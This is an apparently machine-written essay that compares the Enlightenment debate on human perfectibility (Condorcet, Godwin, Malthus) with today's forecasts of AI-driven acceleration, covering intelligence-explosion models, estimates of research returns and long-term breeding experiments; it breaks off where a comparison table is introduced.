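# Arguments from accelerating progress: the Enlightenment debate on human perfectibility and today's AI forecasts

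## The perfectibility debate and today's AI forecasts

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus wrote that the great question of his time was whether humanity would start forward "with accelerated velocity" towards unlimited improvement or swing forever between happiness and misery, never getting near its goal. The dispute over this question is known as the perfectibility debate. The Marquis de Condorcet in France and William Godwin in England held that growing knowledge would keep improving human life, with no limit that anyone could specify. Malthus thought they had overlooked a difficulty that defeated their whole argument, and he said so with some regret because he found their picture of the future delightful.

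Today's AI forecasts revive the argument from accelerating progress, with AI in the place that print and public instruction held in the 1790s. Heads of the leading AI companies forecast that machines able to do research will produce a century of scientific progress in a few years and defeat many diseases. Other people who accept much of the same reasoning expect such machines to end humanity. The old and new arguments are similar enough that an objection to Condorcet often applies to an AI forecast too, and anyone can now check the older forecasts against two centuries of events.

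### The people and their books

Jean-Jacques Rousseau brought the word "perfectibility" into philosophy, according to *The Birth of the Idea of Perfectibility* (2019), which follows the word's history up to today's transhumanists, people who hope to improve body and mind with technology. In *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality Among Men* (1755), Rousseau used it for the ability to learn, and so to take on habits that nature did not provide, which he thought set humans apart from other animals. He drew no hopeful conclusion from this. In his story, people left a simple early state, acquired private property, and ended up with slavery and despotism.

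Godwin (1756–1836) began as a dissenting minister, a Protestant preacher outside the Church of England, but left the ministry to earn his living as a writer. He published *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* in February 1793, in the excitement that followed the French Revolution. He argued that government corrupts people and keeps them ignorant, and that it will have less and less to do as knowledge spreads. The book made him famous at once. He revised it twice and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), toned down some of the more utopian statements in the second edition. That edition went on sale at the end of 1795 and the third at the end of 1797, though their title pages are dated 1796 and 1798.

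Condorcet (1743–1794) was a mathematician who took part in the French Revolution and then fell out with the faction that won. He went into hiding to avoid arrest and there wrote the *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, planned as the introduction to a much longer work. Nine of its chapters, which he called epochs, trace humanity from hunting bands to the French Republic, and a tenth offers conjectures about the future. He died in a prison cell. *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, a St Andrews University page of extracts, leaves open whether the cause was natural, murder or suicide. The *Sketch* was published in 1795, so Godwin could not have read the published book before writing his first edition. Condorcet argued mainly from the history of the sciences and Godwin from a theory of how reasons move people to act, but they reached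 much the same conclusions.

Malthus started writing his *Essay* after a conversation with a friend about one of Godwin's later essays, and he named both Godwin and Condorcet in the subtitle. His main objection was that population multiplies when nothing checks it, while the food supply grows only by steady additions, so want always returns. Condorcet had died four years before the *Essay* appeared, but Godwin answered it twice. In *Thoughts Occasioned by the Perusal of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801) he replied to several critics at once and admitted errors of his own, and in 1820 he published a long critique of the *Essay*. By 1801 English opinion had turned against the Revolution and against Godwin, and the first reply did little for his reputation.

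### What "perfectible" meant

Keith Michael Baker, who translated Condorcet's tenth epoch for *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (2004), remarks that the English word "perfectibility" now suggests absolute perfection more strongly than the French term did in the eighteenth century. He mostly prefers "amelioration" and "betterment". In the revised text of *Political Justice*, which Anarchy Archives reproduces online, Godwin explains that a perfectible being can go on improving for ever. He adds that this is the opposite of being able to reach perfection, because whoever reached perfection would have no improvement left to make.

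Perfectibility in this sense is the capacity to be improved without an assignable end, meaning that nobody can say where improvement would stop, though it may stop somewhere. Condorcet called such progress "indefinite", but copyists have not always kept the word. In the St Andrews extracts he calls human perfectibility "absolutely infinite", which is a stronger claim than the "absolutely indefinite" of the 1796 English printing.

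Both men wrote sentences that go further than the definition, which gave critics some basis for reading them as promising perfection. Godwin added that people can attain every excellence they can conceive, except where the structure of their bodies plainly rules it out. Condorcet wrote in *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* (the 1796 English version) that the gains from equality could have "no limit but the absolute perfection of the human species".

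### The forecast from AI

The most careful statement of the modern forecast is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His essay defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology and engineering. Such a system can do whatever a person working at a computer can do, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work on a task for days or weeks on its own. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.

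Once such AI exists, Amodei expects it to deliver in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100. Those figures imply a speed-up of between fivefold and twentyfold, and he speaks of at least tenfold. He bases this on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring living systems or intervening in them, arguably drives more than half of the progress in biology. He argues that a shortage of talent holds back these discoveries. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many researchers, or many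 copies of an AI, could pursue them at the same time.

He thinks far more progress is possible, even a thousand years' worth in the same 5 to 10 years. But he does not believe a century's worth can happen in a single year, because animal experiments and new instruments would then have to work the first time.

The evidence is thin in places, and Amodei calls the result a guess. Researchers who make one great discovery get money and staff to make another, so repeated success is weaker evidence of raw ability than he suggests, and the CRISPR delay is easy to see only in hindsight. Still, the form of the forecast makes it hard to dismiss. It counts time from the arrival of powerful AI, so doubts about the arrival date don't affect it. And because Amodei compares progress with what humans would have achieved without AI, he doesn't need a view on where progress ends.

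Amodei has since repeated the forecast in shorter form. In a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, he said that because of AI, four diseases could no longer be major unsolved problems for medicine in less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) reports the remark and notes that in 2024 he had made the timing depend on powerful AI appearing first.

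Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, claims more. In a 2026 conversation at Stanford's business school, he said the coming change would be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast, with a century of transformation in a decade. That October, he told the Wall Street Journal that the first step was to solve intelligence and the second was to solve everything else. Both remarks appear in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview.

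These forecasts also use the terms "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual work, a higher bar than Amodei's powerful AI. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. People in the industry also speak of "takeoff", which Fortune (2025) explains as the moment when AI begins to improve itself. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described an early and partial form of this, in which researchers use AI to speed up AI research. He wondered what would follow if they could do a decade's research in a year or a month.

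The "singularity" of his title is a term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise in 2005. According to Fortune (2026), Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level and then accelerate until humans and computers merged. Amodei rejects the most extreme scenario, in which a superior intelligence remakes the world within seconds or days, arguing that building hardware and running experiments take time however clever the planner is.

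### The argument they share

Condorcet, Godwin and the AI forecasters all reason from a record of past progress to progress still to come. Condorcet wrote that natural scientists trust the laws of nature to stay constant, and he saw no reason to exempt the development of human faculties, provided that nobody claims more certainty than the observations support. Malthus accepted that rule and acknowledged his opponents' best case, that humanity has come a great way from the savage state and it is hard to say where it will stop. But he demanded evidence of an actual trend. A writer who thinks that man will turn into an ostrich, he said, ought first to show that necks are getting longer. The dispute is therefore about which trends exist and how far each will continue.

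The argument from accelerating progress has five premises.

1. Knowledge speeds its own growth. Condorcet thought that better science makes for better teaching, which in turn speeds up science. A young man leaving school in his day, he noted, might know more of the principles of mathematics than Newton had. Godwin compared the spread of truth to a falling body that gathers speed, since every convert goes on to convince others. Altman's version is AI that helps researchers to build better AI.

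2. No limit to that growth is known. Condorcet announced that "no bounds have been fixed to the improvement of the human faculties". Godwin wrote that the lines which seem to mark the end of our powers often draw back, like mist from a lake, as we approach them. Hassabis, talking about the benefits people will feel from AI, says that he sees hard things ahead and no insurmountable ones.

3. Success in some fields extends to the rest. Condorcet expected a universal scientific language to make the march of every science as sure as that of mathematics. Godwin's chapter *Human Inventions Susceptible of Perpetual Improvement* starts from language and the alphabet and moves on to ethics with a question: if every other science can grow, why not morals? Hassabis takes the same step when he goes from intelligence to "everything else". Amodei is warier. He offers AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that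 predicts the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle, and admits that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

4. Nothing scarce holds the rest back. Condorcet himself raised the worry that a growing population might outrun its means of living. He replied that the day was very remote, and that by then people would think it their duty to give children happiness and not merely existence. Malthus thought the difficulty insurmountable. Amodei holds a weaker premise than Condorcet did: he grants that data, slow experiments and human institutions will limit what intelligence can do at first, and expects intelligence to find ways round most of them over time.

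5. Knowledge becomes well-being. Condorcet believed that nature had linked "truth, happiness, and virtue" in a chain that nobody could break, and Godwin that a person who fully grasps a good reason will infallibly act on it. Amodei claims something like this only for medicine, where new treatments, once they exist, generally do reach patients. He is less confident about poverty, because corruption and weak institutions stand in the way, and he says outright that victory over disease and poverty would still leave major causes of suffering in place.

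If all five premises hold, human life will change beyond recognition, and nobody can say in advance where the change will stop. Condorcet and Godwin needed every premise at close to full strength because they claimed that improvement had no foreseeable end. Amodei can rely on much weaker premises. His forecast could survive a limit on biological knowledge, as long as a century of ordinary progress would not reach it. He could even give up most of the first premise, because his forecast could still rely on millions of AI researchers if they never improved. It depends far more on whether AI's skill in other fields carries over to biology, and on whether laboratories can keep up.

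Forecasters who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity accept the optimists' first three premises but disagree with them about what purposes that knowledge will serve.

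## Progress that speeds itself up

The argument from accelerating progress assumes that knowledge speeds its own growth through feedback. Condorcet described this process in words, and AI researchers now try to quantify a similar process in their own field. Both accounts face the same difficulty. Even when one advance helps with the next, the next may take longer, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first.

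### Condorcet's loop

Condorcet was answering the objection that progress would stop once facts became so numerous and tangled that mastering them used up all a scholar's powers. He replied that the mind doesn't have to grow as long as its methods improve. As facts pile up, people sort them into classes, let a few general facts stand for many particular ones, and find simpler ways of writing things down. A result that once took the best minds of an age enormous labour becomes a proof that an ordinary student can follow, so the same strength of mind takes in more than before. He remarked that a machine must lose speed to gain force, but he thought better methods of discovery add to both.

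Condorcet thought that advances in science improved teaching, which in turn advanced science, and he expected this effect to keep increasing. He claimed that a school-leaver of his time knew more mathematics than Newton and could calculate with an ease unknown in Newton's day. He thought that students had made similar gains, with some qualifications, in every science.

Wider schooling would also produce more researchers. Even in the most enlightened countries, he estimated, scarcely one in fifty of the people born with talent got the instruction they needed to develop it. Less gifted people could help too, because botany, mineralogy and the study of the weather need observations from many places, and even sciences that depend on solitary thought gain from small improvements that take no great intellect.

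Some of these mechanisms can speed up progress for longer than others. Schooling every talented child instead of one in fifty multiplies the supply of trained talent by fifty, but a country can do that only once. Methods could go on improving for much longer, but the student who knows more than Newton is weak evidence that better methods speed up discovery. He shows that learning a result takes far less work than finding it, which doesn't mean he will find anything new sooner than Newton did. By Condorcet's own account, better teaching only keeps pace with the growth of science, so that people of equal talent will reach the current state of knowledge at the same age in every generation. The acceleration then has to come from better tools for discovery or from more discoverers, and these have to more than offset any increase in the difficulty of the remaining discoveries, which Condorcet did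 not quantify.

### The jury theorem

Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, argues that Condorcet was the first person to model an intelligence explosion mathematically. The model is Condorcet's jury theorem, from his 1785 book on voting.

The theorem concerns a group of people who vote on whether a statement is true. If each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is better than one half, and the voters judge independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than the minority. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1.

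Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432), which adds up to about 65%. The same calculation gives about 75% for 11 voters and about 98% for 101, and another 900 voters add only two points. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

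Voters' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If on half of all questions everybody copies one newspaper, which is right 60% of the time, and on the other half people judge for themselves, the majority will be right at most 80% of the time, however large the electorate.

Prasad calls the approach to certainty "Condorcet's singularity". But in discussions of AI, a singularity usually means a curve that rises to infinity by some date, while the curve in the jury theorem levels off as it nears certainty. The theorem relates a group's accuracy to its size and doesn't describe how fast either changes.

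Progress speeds up through a separate feedback loop, which Prasad also describes. Groups that judge better improve instruction, which makes each member more accurate, and they improve technology and health, which makes the population larger. This feedback is real, and the tenth epoch contains the part about schooling, but it can't push a group's accuracy on a given question past 1. If anything accelerates without a known end, it is the number of questions people settle, which the theorem doesn't cover.

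Prasad defines an intelligence explosion broadly, as roughly an acceleration of knowledge that radically changes humanity. Condorcet expected this and can reasonably be called an early source of the idea. The claim that he modelled it mathematically doesn't hold up. In the *Sketch* he promised proofs in the larger work, but he died before he could supply them.

### Good's machine and the condition it needs

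The modern version begins with the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and "the intelligence of man would ...".

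A machine researcher removes one limit on Condorcet's loop. Raising and educating a new generation of scientists takes two decades, while a company can copy a trained AI at once. But Good was too quick to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument gives a reason to think the second machine will be better than the first, but it doesn't show whether the third will take more or less time to build than the second.

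Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy model to show how software progress could either speed up or slow down. They imagine that AI already does all AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so that only software can improve. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to make the software twice as efficient. The same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after it eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling needs only three papers, and each later one again needs 1.5 times as many as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress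 speeds up only if the difficulty grows more slowly than the AI workforce.

The returns to research, written r, are the number of times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Each time software's performance doubles, the total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double it again, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If the software itself does the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. This formula assumes that AIs do all the research, that the stock of chips is fixed, and that having many researchers work in parallel causes no loss.

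If the first doubling takes twelve months, the formula gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | All doublings together, if no limit intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | about 41 months |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 12, 11.5, 11, 10.5 | about 23 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | no end |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | no end |

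Progress accelerates when r is above one, but if r is only slightly above one, the acceleration is slow for years. When r is below one, progress eventually fizzles, but it can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

Nobody expects infinite progress in month 41, because any fixed stock of hardware has some limit and r must eventually fall. Ord adds the less familiar objection that AI improves in rounds, since each new model must be trained before it can help build the next one. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, progress may still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by any date, however much each round achieves. For that to happen, the length of a round would have to shrink towards zero fast enough, which he thinks highly unlikely. Training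 runs for the largest models can take three months or more.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into twenty months. This works in theory as long as the runs keep getting shorter, but Eth and Davidson accept that it might not work in practice. Ord's point rules out progress becoming infinitely fast at a finite date, but progress could still become very fast.

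### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. For AI software, they usually measure improvement by efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a program needs to reach the same score. They usually measure effort by counting the people who publish in the field.

Eth and Davidson rely mostly on estimates of this kind by the research group Epoch. For image recognition, where training became twice as efficient about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, the central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for the other fields, which are further from today's AI, are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for one branch of machine learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

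They then raise their best guess for r to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures miss some gains, such as entirely new abilities and improvements made after the main training. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and software might have improved less without that growth, so they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2. Both adjustments are judgement calls, and the downward one alone is enough to take an r of 1.4 below 1. They put the chance of a software explosion at between 30% and 60%, assuming that hardware stays constant and nobody steps in to prevent it.

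In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also among them, so the paper isn't an independent check. It takes its values of r from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which has central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. Only the range for language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, lies wholly above one, running from 1.07 to 3.21.

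From these values, Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software would improve after full automation. They start with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last, so after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today.

That calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers at work would multiply the rate of progress by about 2.6, which looks too high. In the growth theory behind these models, doubling the researchers can at most double the rate, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Using that maximum, with r still at about 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on whether r is above one after full automation.

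Chan and colleagues list several reasons why it might not be, or why it might be higher than they think. Most estimates measure how cheaply a company can train a model. How many AI researchers it can employ depends on how cheaply it can run the model, and nobody knows whether the returns are the same for both. Counting authors may also miss people in neighbouring fields who contributed.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the AI governance institute GovAI, addresses the first of these problems by relying mainly on the cost of running models. He estimates that software efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. These rates are nearly equal, so his estimate of r is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

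Tadepalli's model adds a second condition, that AI must keep learning to do new kinds of research task. Otherwise, the tasks that only humans can do will slow everything else. Simple growth models imply that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

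To measure this, he uses the length, in human working time, of tasks that AI can complete with 50% success. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs a human. AI meets this condition, scoring 3.45 where it needs more than 1. But the 60% comes from the spread of lengths among 96 test tasks, and to get it he has to assume that longer tasks become rarer in the same regular way. The score's range is 0.60 to 8.22.

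He drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this figure as a probability. The results are more informative when broken down by the speed of efficiency progress. No explosions occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest progress, while 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth produced one.

These figures don't show whether a shortage of computing power would hold research back. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and in a software explosion the number of chips doesn't grow along with the number of researchers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in 2025 and got conflicting results. Some of their estimates suggest that extra researchers can make up for missing chips, while others suggest that extra researchers are useless without more chips.

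Chan and colleagues conclude from the evidence that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't change this, because it reduces the compute needed for both by the same proportion. A company that used the freed compute to train larger models would need larger experiments too.

So a lot depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. This makes an intelligence explosion more plausible, although predicting the score of a known design is easier than predicting whether a new one will work at scale. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so his 49% does not account for a shortage of chips to run them on. According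 to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers remain divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

### The record of human research

Human research has grown enormously in the more than two centuries since Condorcet described his loop. Chan and colleagues mention that the number of researchers in the United States rose about a hundredfold over seven decades. They cite a 2020 paper in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues asked whether ideas are getting harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Condorcet was right that the number of researchers in those fields would grow, but the increase has largely gone into maintaining the pace of progress rather than raising it as he expected.

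This does not prove that r is below one. For computer chips, Eth and Davidson cite estimates that the cost of computing halved five to seven times for each doubling of total research spending, which puts r far above one even though chip research kept getting harder. They think those figures may be somewhat too high, and part of the spending went on equipment. Still, chip progress did not accelerate explosively, because better chips mostly did not add to the research effort. A chip twice as good did not give the industry twice as many chip designers. Human research can therefore have a high r and still progress steadily, and automation would change that by letting the product do the research.

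Over a much longer span, something like Condorcet's loop does seem to have accelerated. Ord describes a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that, over the past million years, population grew faster the larger it was. Kremer modelled this as a feedback between population and technology, in which the extra researchers came from population growth. The numbers for early prehistory can only be rough, but this is the best historical support for the general idea that progress speeds itself up.

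### Evidence from inside the AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI research and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic has published more of this evidence than most companies. Fortune reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Claude's share had been in the low single digits in January 2025.

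These changes are striking, but the amount of code is a poor measure of research progress. An engineer can ship eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and a good idea sometimes needs very little code.

Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and that the share had reached 26% by August. According to Tadepalli, the company arrived at such figures by sorting its work on models into 378 categories, weighting each one by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. The company published the totals without the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check which tasks AI has yet to automate or how hard they are.

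A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, but it doesn't mean research became 26 times as fast. If the automated 26% took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, the same staff would do about 1.35 times as much work. AI does help with the rest, so the real effect may be larger. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains haven't yet reached the point where acceleration would sustain itself, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

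People who study the question closely disagree widely about how much a given gain in staff productivity would speed up AI progress. When Anthropic released a preview of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was very sceptical of that estimate. It guessed that staff working about five times as fast would be enough, and that a fortyfold gain would do much more than double the pace.

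Measurements of AI's abilities show that progress sped up, but not why. Epoch AI, which produced many of the estimates of r, keeps an index of AI capabilities, and the best score on it grew almost twice as fast in the most recent two years it covers as in the two years before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and to more training by trial and reward. A new method can speed up progress for a while without any feedback.

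The estimated size of a speed-up also depends on when the analyst assumes it began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's own version of the same trend, estimates that progress became 1.86 times as fast if the speed-up began with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with the next version, Claude Opus 4.6. The second estimate covers only the two months up to the Mythos preview, too short a time to tell a new trend from one unusually good model.

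### What to measure

Condorcet wrote that when the good and bad effects of laws and institutions nearly balance, nobody can tell at a glance which are greater, and calculation is needed. An r close to one is a similar near balance. Rising curves don't settle whether progress is speeding itself up, because AI companies were hiring people and buying chips throughout, and both would have sped up progress without any feedback.

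The most useful measurement is how fast the cost of running AI on a fixed task is falling at the leading companies. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, against 24% for all his other inputs together. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. The companies hold the data, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report it, along with how they divide research spending among human staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Without knowing that split, nobody can separate the effect of more research labour from the effect of more hardware. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already published an independent assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

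Two further measurements would test the assumptions behind the formula for r. One is the time between a new model and the next one it helps build, and whether that time is still falling. The other is what happens to software progress when the number of chips stops growing. No leading company has stopped buying chips, so measuring this would require an experiment. For example, several research teams could each get the same fixed number of chips for a year and run a different number of AI researchers, and their discoveries could then be compared.

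## An unknown limit is not the absence of a limit

A process can speed itself up for a long time and still reach a limit, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. The second premise of the argument from accelerating progress is that nobody knows of a limit to the growth of knowledge. That is true, but it doesn't follow that there is no limit. Malthus accused Condorcet of making this mistaken inference.

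### What Condorcet meant by "indefinite"

Condorcet explained what he meant by "indefinite" in a passage on the average length of life, because there he could express progress in numbers or as a line. He believed that the average would keep rising forever, barring some physical upheaval of the world, and that it might either approach a limit without reaching it or, given enough time, pass any value we could name. He called growth without a limit indefinite in the strictest sense, and growth towards a limit "equally indefinite to us" if we can't say where the limit lies.

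Growth towards a limit and growth without one can look alike for a long time. Suppose that average life lengthens by 10 years in one century, 5 in the next and 2.5 in the one after, halving each time. It rises for ever, yet the total gain never reaches 20 years. Suppose instead that the gains are 10 years, then a half of 10, a third of 10, a quarter of 10 and so on. After three centuries the totals are 17.5 and 18.3 years, a difference too small for most eighteenth-century registers of deaths to show. After ten centuries they are 19.98 and 29.3 years, and the second total will eventually pass any figure. But it reaches 100 years only after more than 12,000 centuries, so growth without a limit can matter less in practice than growth towards a high one.

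Condorcet admitted that he didn't know which kind of growth applied to human perfectibility, and that we can't even tell whether the laws of nature have set a limit. He was less careful near the start of the same chapter, where he promised the strongest reasons to believe that "nature has fixed no limits to our hopes". He also left out the possibilities that progress might reach a limit and stop, or go into reverse, and he gave no argument in this passage against either.

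### The sheep and the carnation

Malthus replied with an example from livestock breeding. Cattle breeders had a maxim that they could breed to any degree of refinement they pleased, on the grounds that some offspring have the desired qualities to a greater degree than their parents. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and small legs. Malthus reasoned that if the maxim were true, enough generations of breeding would shrink the heads and legs almost to nothing. He considered this absurd and concluded that there must be a limit, even though nobody could see where it was.

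He called such a limit "undefined" and insisted that this is very different from "unlimited". He could not say at what point the sheep would stop improving, but he could say that their heads and legs would never be as small as a rat's, however long the breeding went on. He made the same argument about flowers. Gardeners had made the carnation larger, and it would be presumptuous to claim to have seen the finest one that could ever grow. But no gardener would ever grow one the size of a large cabbage.

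One possible objection is that the carnation is a special case, because so heavy a flower would obviously break its stalk. Malthus replied that people know this only from experience of how weak carnation stalks are, since plenty of other materials would hold up a cabbage. He thought that people know human mortality in the same way. Nobody in 1798 could say why one plant lives for a year and another for ages, and his only reason for concluding that people are mortal was that every age had observed it.

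Malthus's sheep are a counterexample to the inference that whatever has improved, and has no known limit, has no limit. They don't show that anything else has a limit. For human life, Malthus had to rely on the separate claim that nobody had ever observed the natural lifespan getting longer.

He also went too far in concluding that the breeders' maxim must be false. If breeders shortened a sheep's 20-centimetre head by 1 centimetre in the first generation, and by half the previous amount in each later one, some offspring would always improve on their parents, as the maxim requires, but the head would never get below 18 centimetres. This is growth towards a bound, one of the two possibilities Condorcet described. The examples of the rat and the cabbage refute only the other, growth past every bound.

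The points Malthus named are also very far off. A breeder who learns that his sheep will never have a head as small as a rat's still doesn't know whether he can make the head a tenth smaller. Malthus wrote as if improvement had to be either small with an undefined limit or unlimited. He passed over the case that matters most for forecasts, a very large improvement with an undefined limit.

### A century of maize

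Breeders have since run the kind of experiment that Malthus imagined. In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began breeding four strains from a single variety of maize, Burr's White, selecting one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. By 2005 breeders had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil and 105 for high protein (Dudley 2007, *From Means to QTL*).

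The starting maize had 8–12% protein and 4–6% oil. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* reports that after 100 generations the high strains reached 32% protein and 20% oil, while the low strains fell to 4% and 1%. The low strains then stopped changing. It was already clear in 1896, when Hopkins began the experiment, that oil could not fall below 0%. The review *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the end of progress to a limit of measurement in the low-oil strain and a limit of physiology in the low-protein strain, since the seed presumably needs some protein to survive. Dudley found no limit in the high strains.

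Even people working on the experiment could have mistaken a pause for a limit. In the 1949 crop, after 50 generations, the high-protein strain had 19.45% protein, and Leng and Woodworth noted in *Illinois chemical strains* that its composition had changed little for a number of generations. An observer would have had good reason to put the limit near 20%, but the strain later reached 32%.

Extending the trend was no more accurate than predicting that progress would stop. Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, checked the predictions after 61 generations and reported that extrapolated trend lines were seriously wrong in at least 9 of 12 cases. A standard formula for the response to selection also did badly. He predicted the high-oil strain very accurately only by analysing the parts of the kernel that determine its oil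 content, so he had to know what was producing the gains.

Results from other breeding experiments vary. Mice bred for body weight over more than 140 generations came to weigh almost three times as much as unselected mice, according to *Genomic characterization of the world's longest selection experiment in mouse*. But three of four lines of mice bred to run further on exercise wheels hit a limit after only about 22 generations. According to *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice*, such limits often appear while plenty of genetic variation remains, so breeders can't predict them just by checking whether the useful genes have run out. Sometimes the limit lies in another part of the body. Chickens bred for larger breasts need more oxygen than their lungs can supply, and they develop lung disease.

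*First Evidence of Realized Selection Response on Fillet Yield in Rainbow Trout* draws Malthus's distinction in almost his own terms when it explains that no trout can be 100% fillet, but nobody knows the real biological limit. The breeding record supports Malthus's claim that an undefined limit is still a limit. It does not support his assumption that improvement before the limit will be small, since protein in the Illinois maize roughly tripled and was still rising.

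### Why early growth hides the ceiling

The difficulty Leng ran into is a general one. Epidemics, populations and the spread of new technologies often follow an S-curve, which starts out like exponential growth and then flattens towards a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why people who fit such curves so often get the future wrong. The commonest S-curve is the logistic curve, which follows this rule:

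growth per unit of time = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the present size, L is the ceiling, and k is the rate at which the process would grow if there were no ceiling. The part in brackets slows growth as y approaches L. When y is 1% of the ceiling, growth runs at 99% of the exponential rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it still runs at 90%. Growth falls to half the exponential rate only when y reaches half the ceiling, which is also the point where the curve stops getting steeper.

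The following table compares three processes that start at 1 and would double once per period if nothing slowed them.

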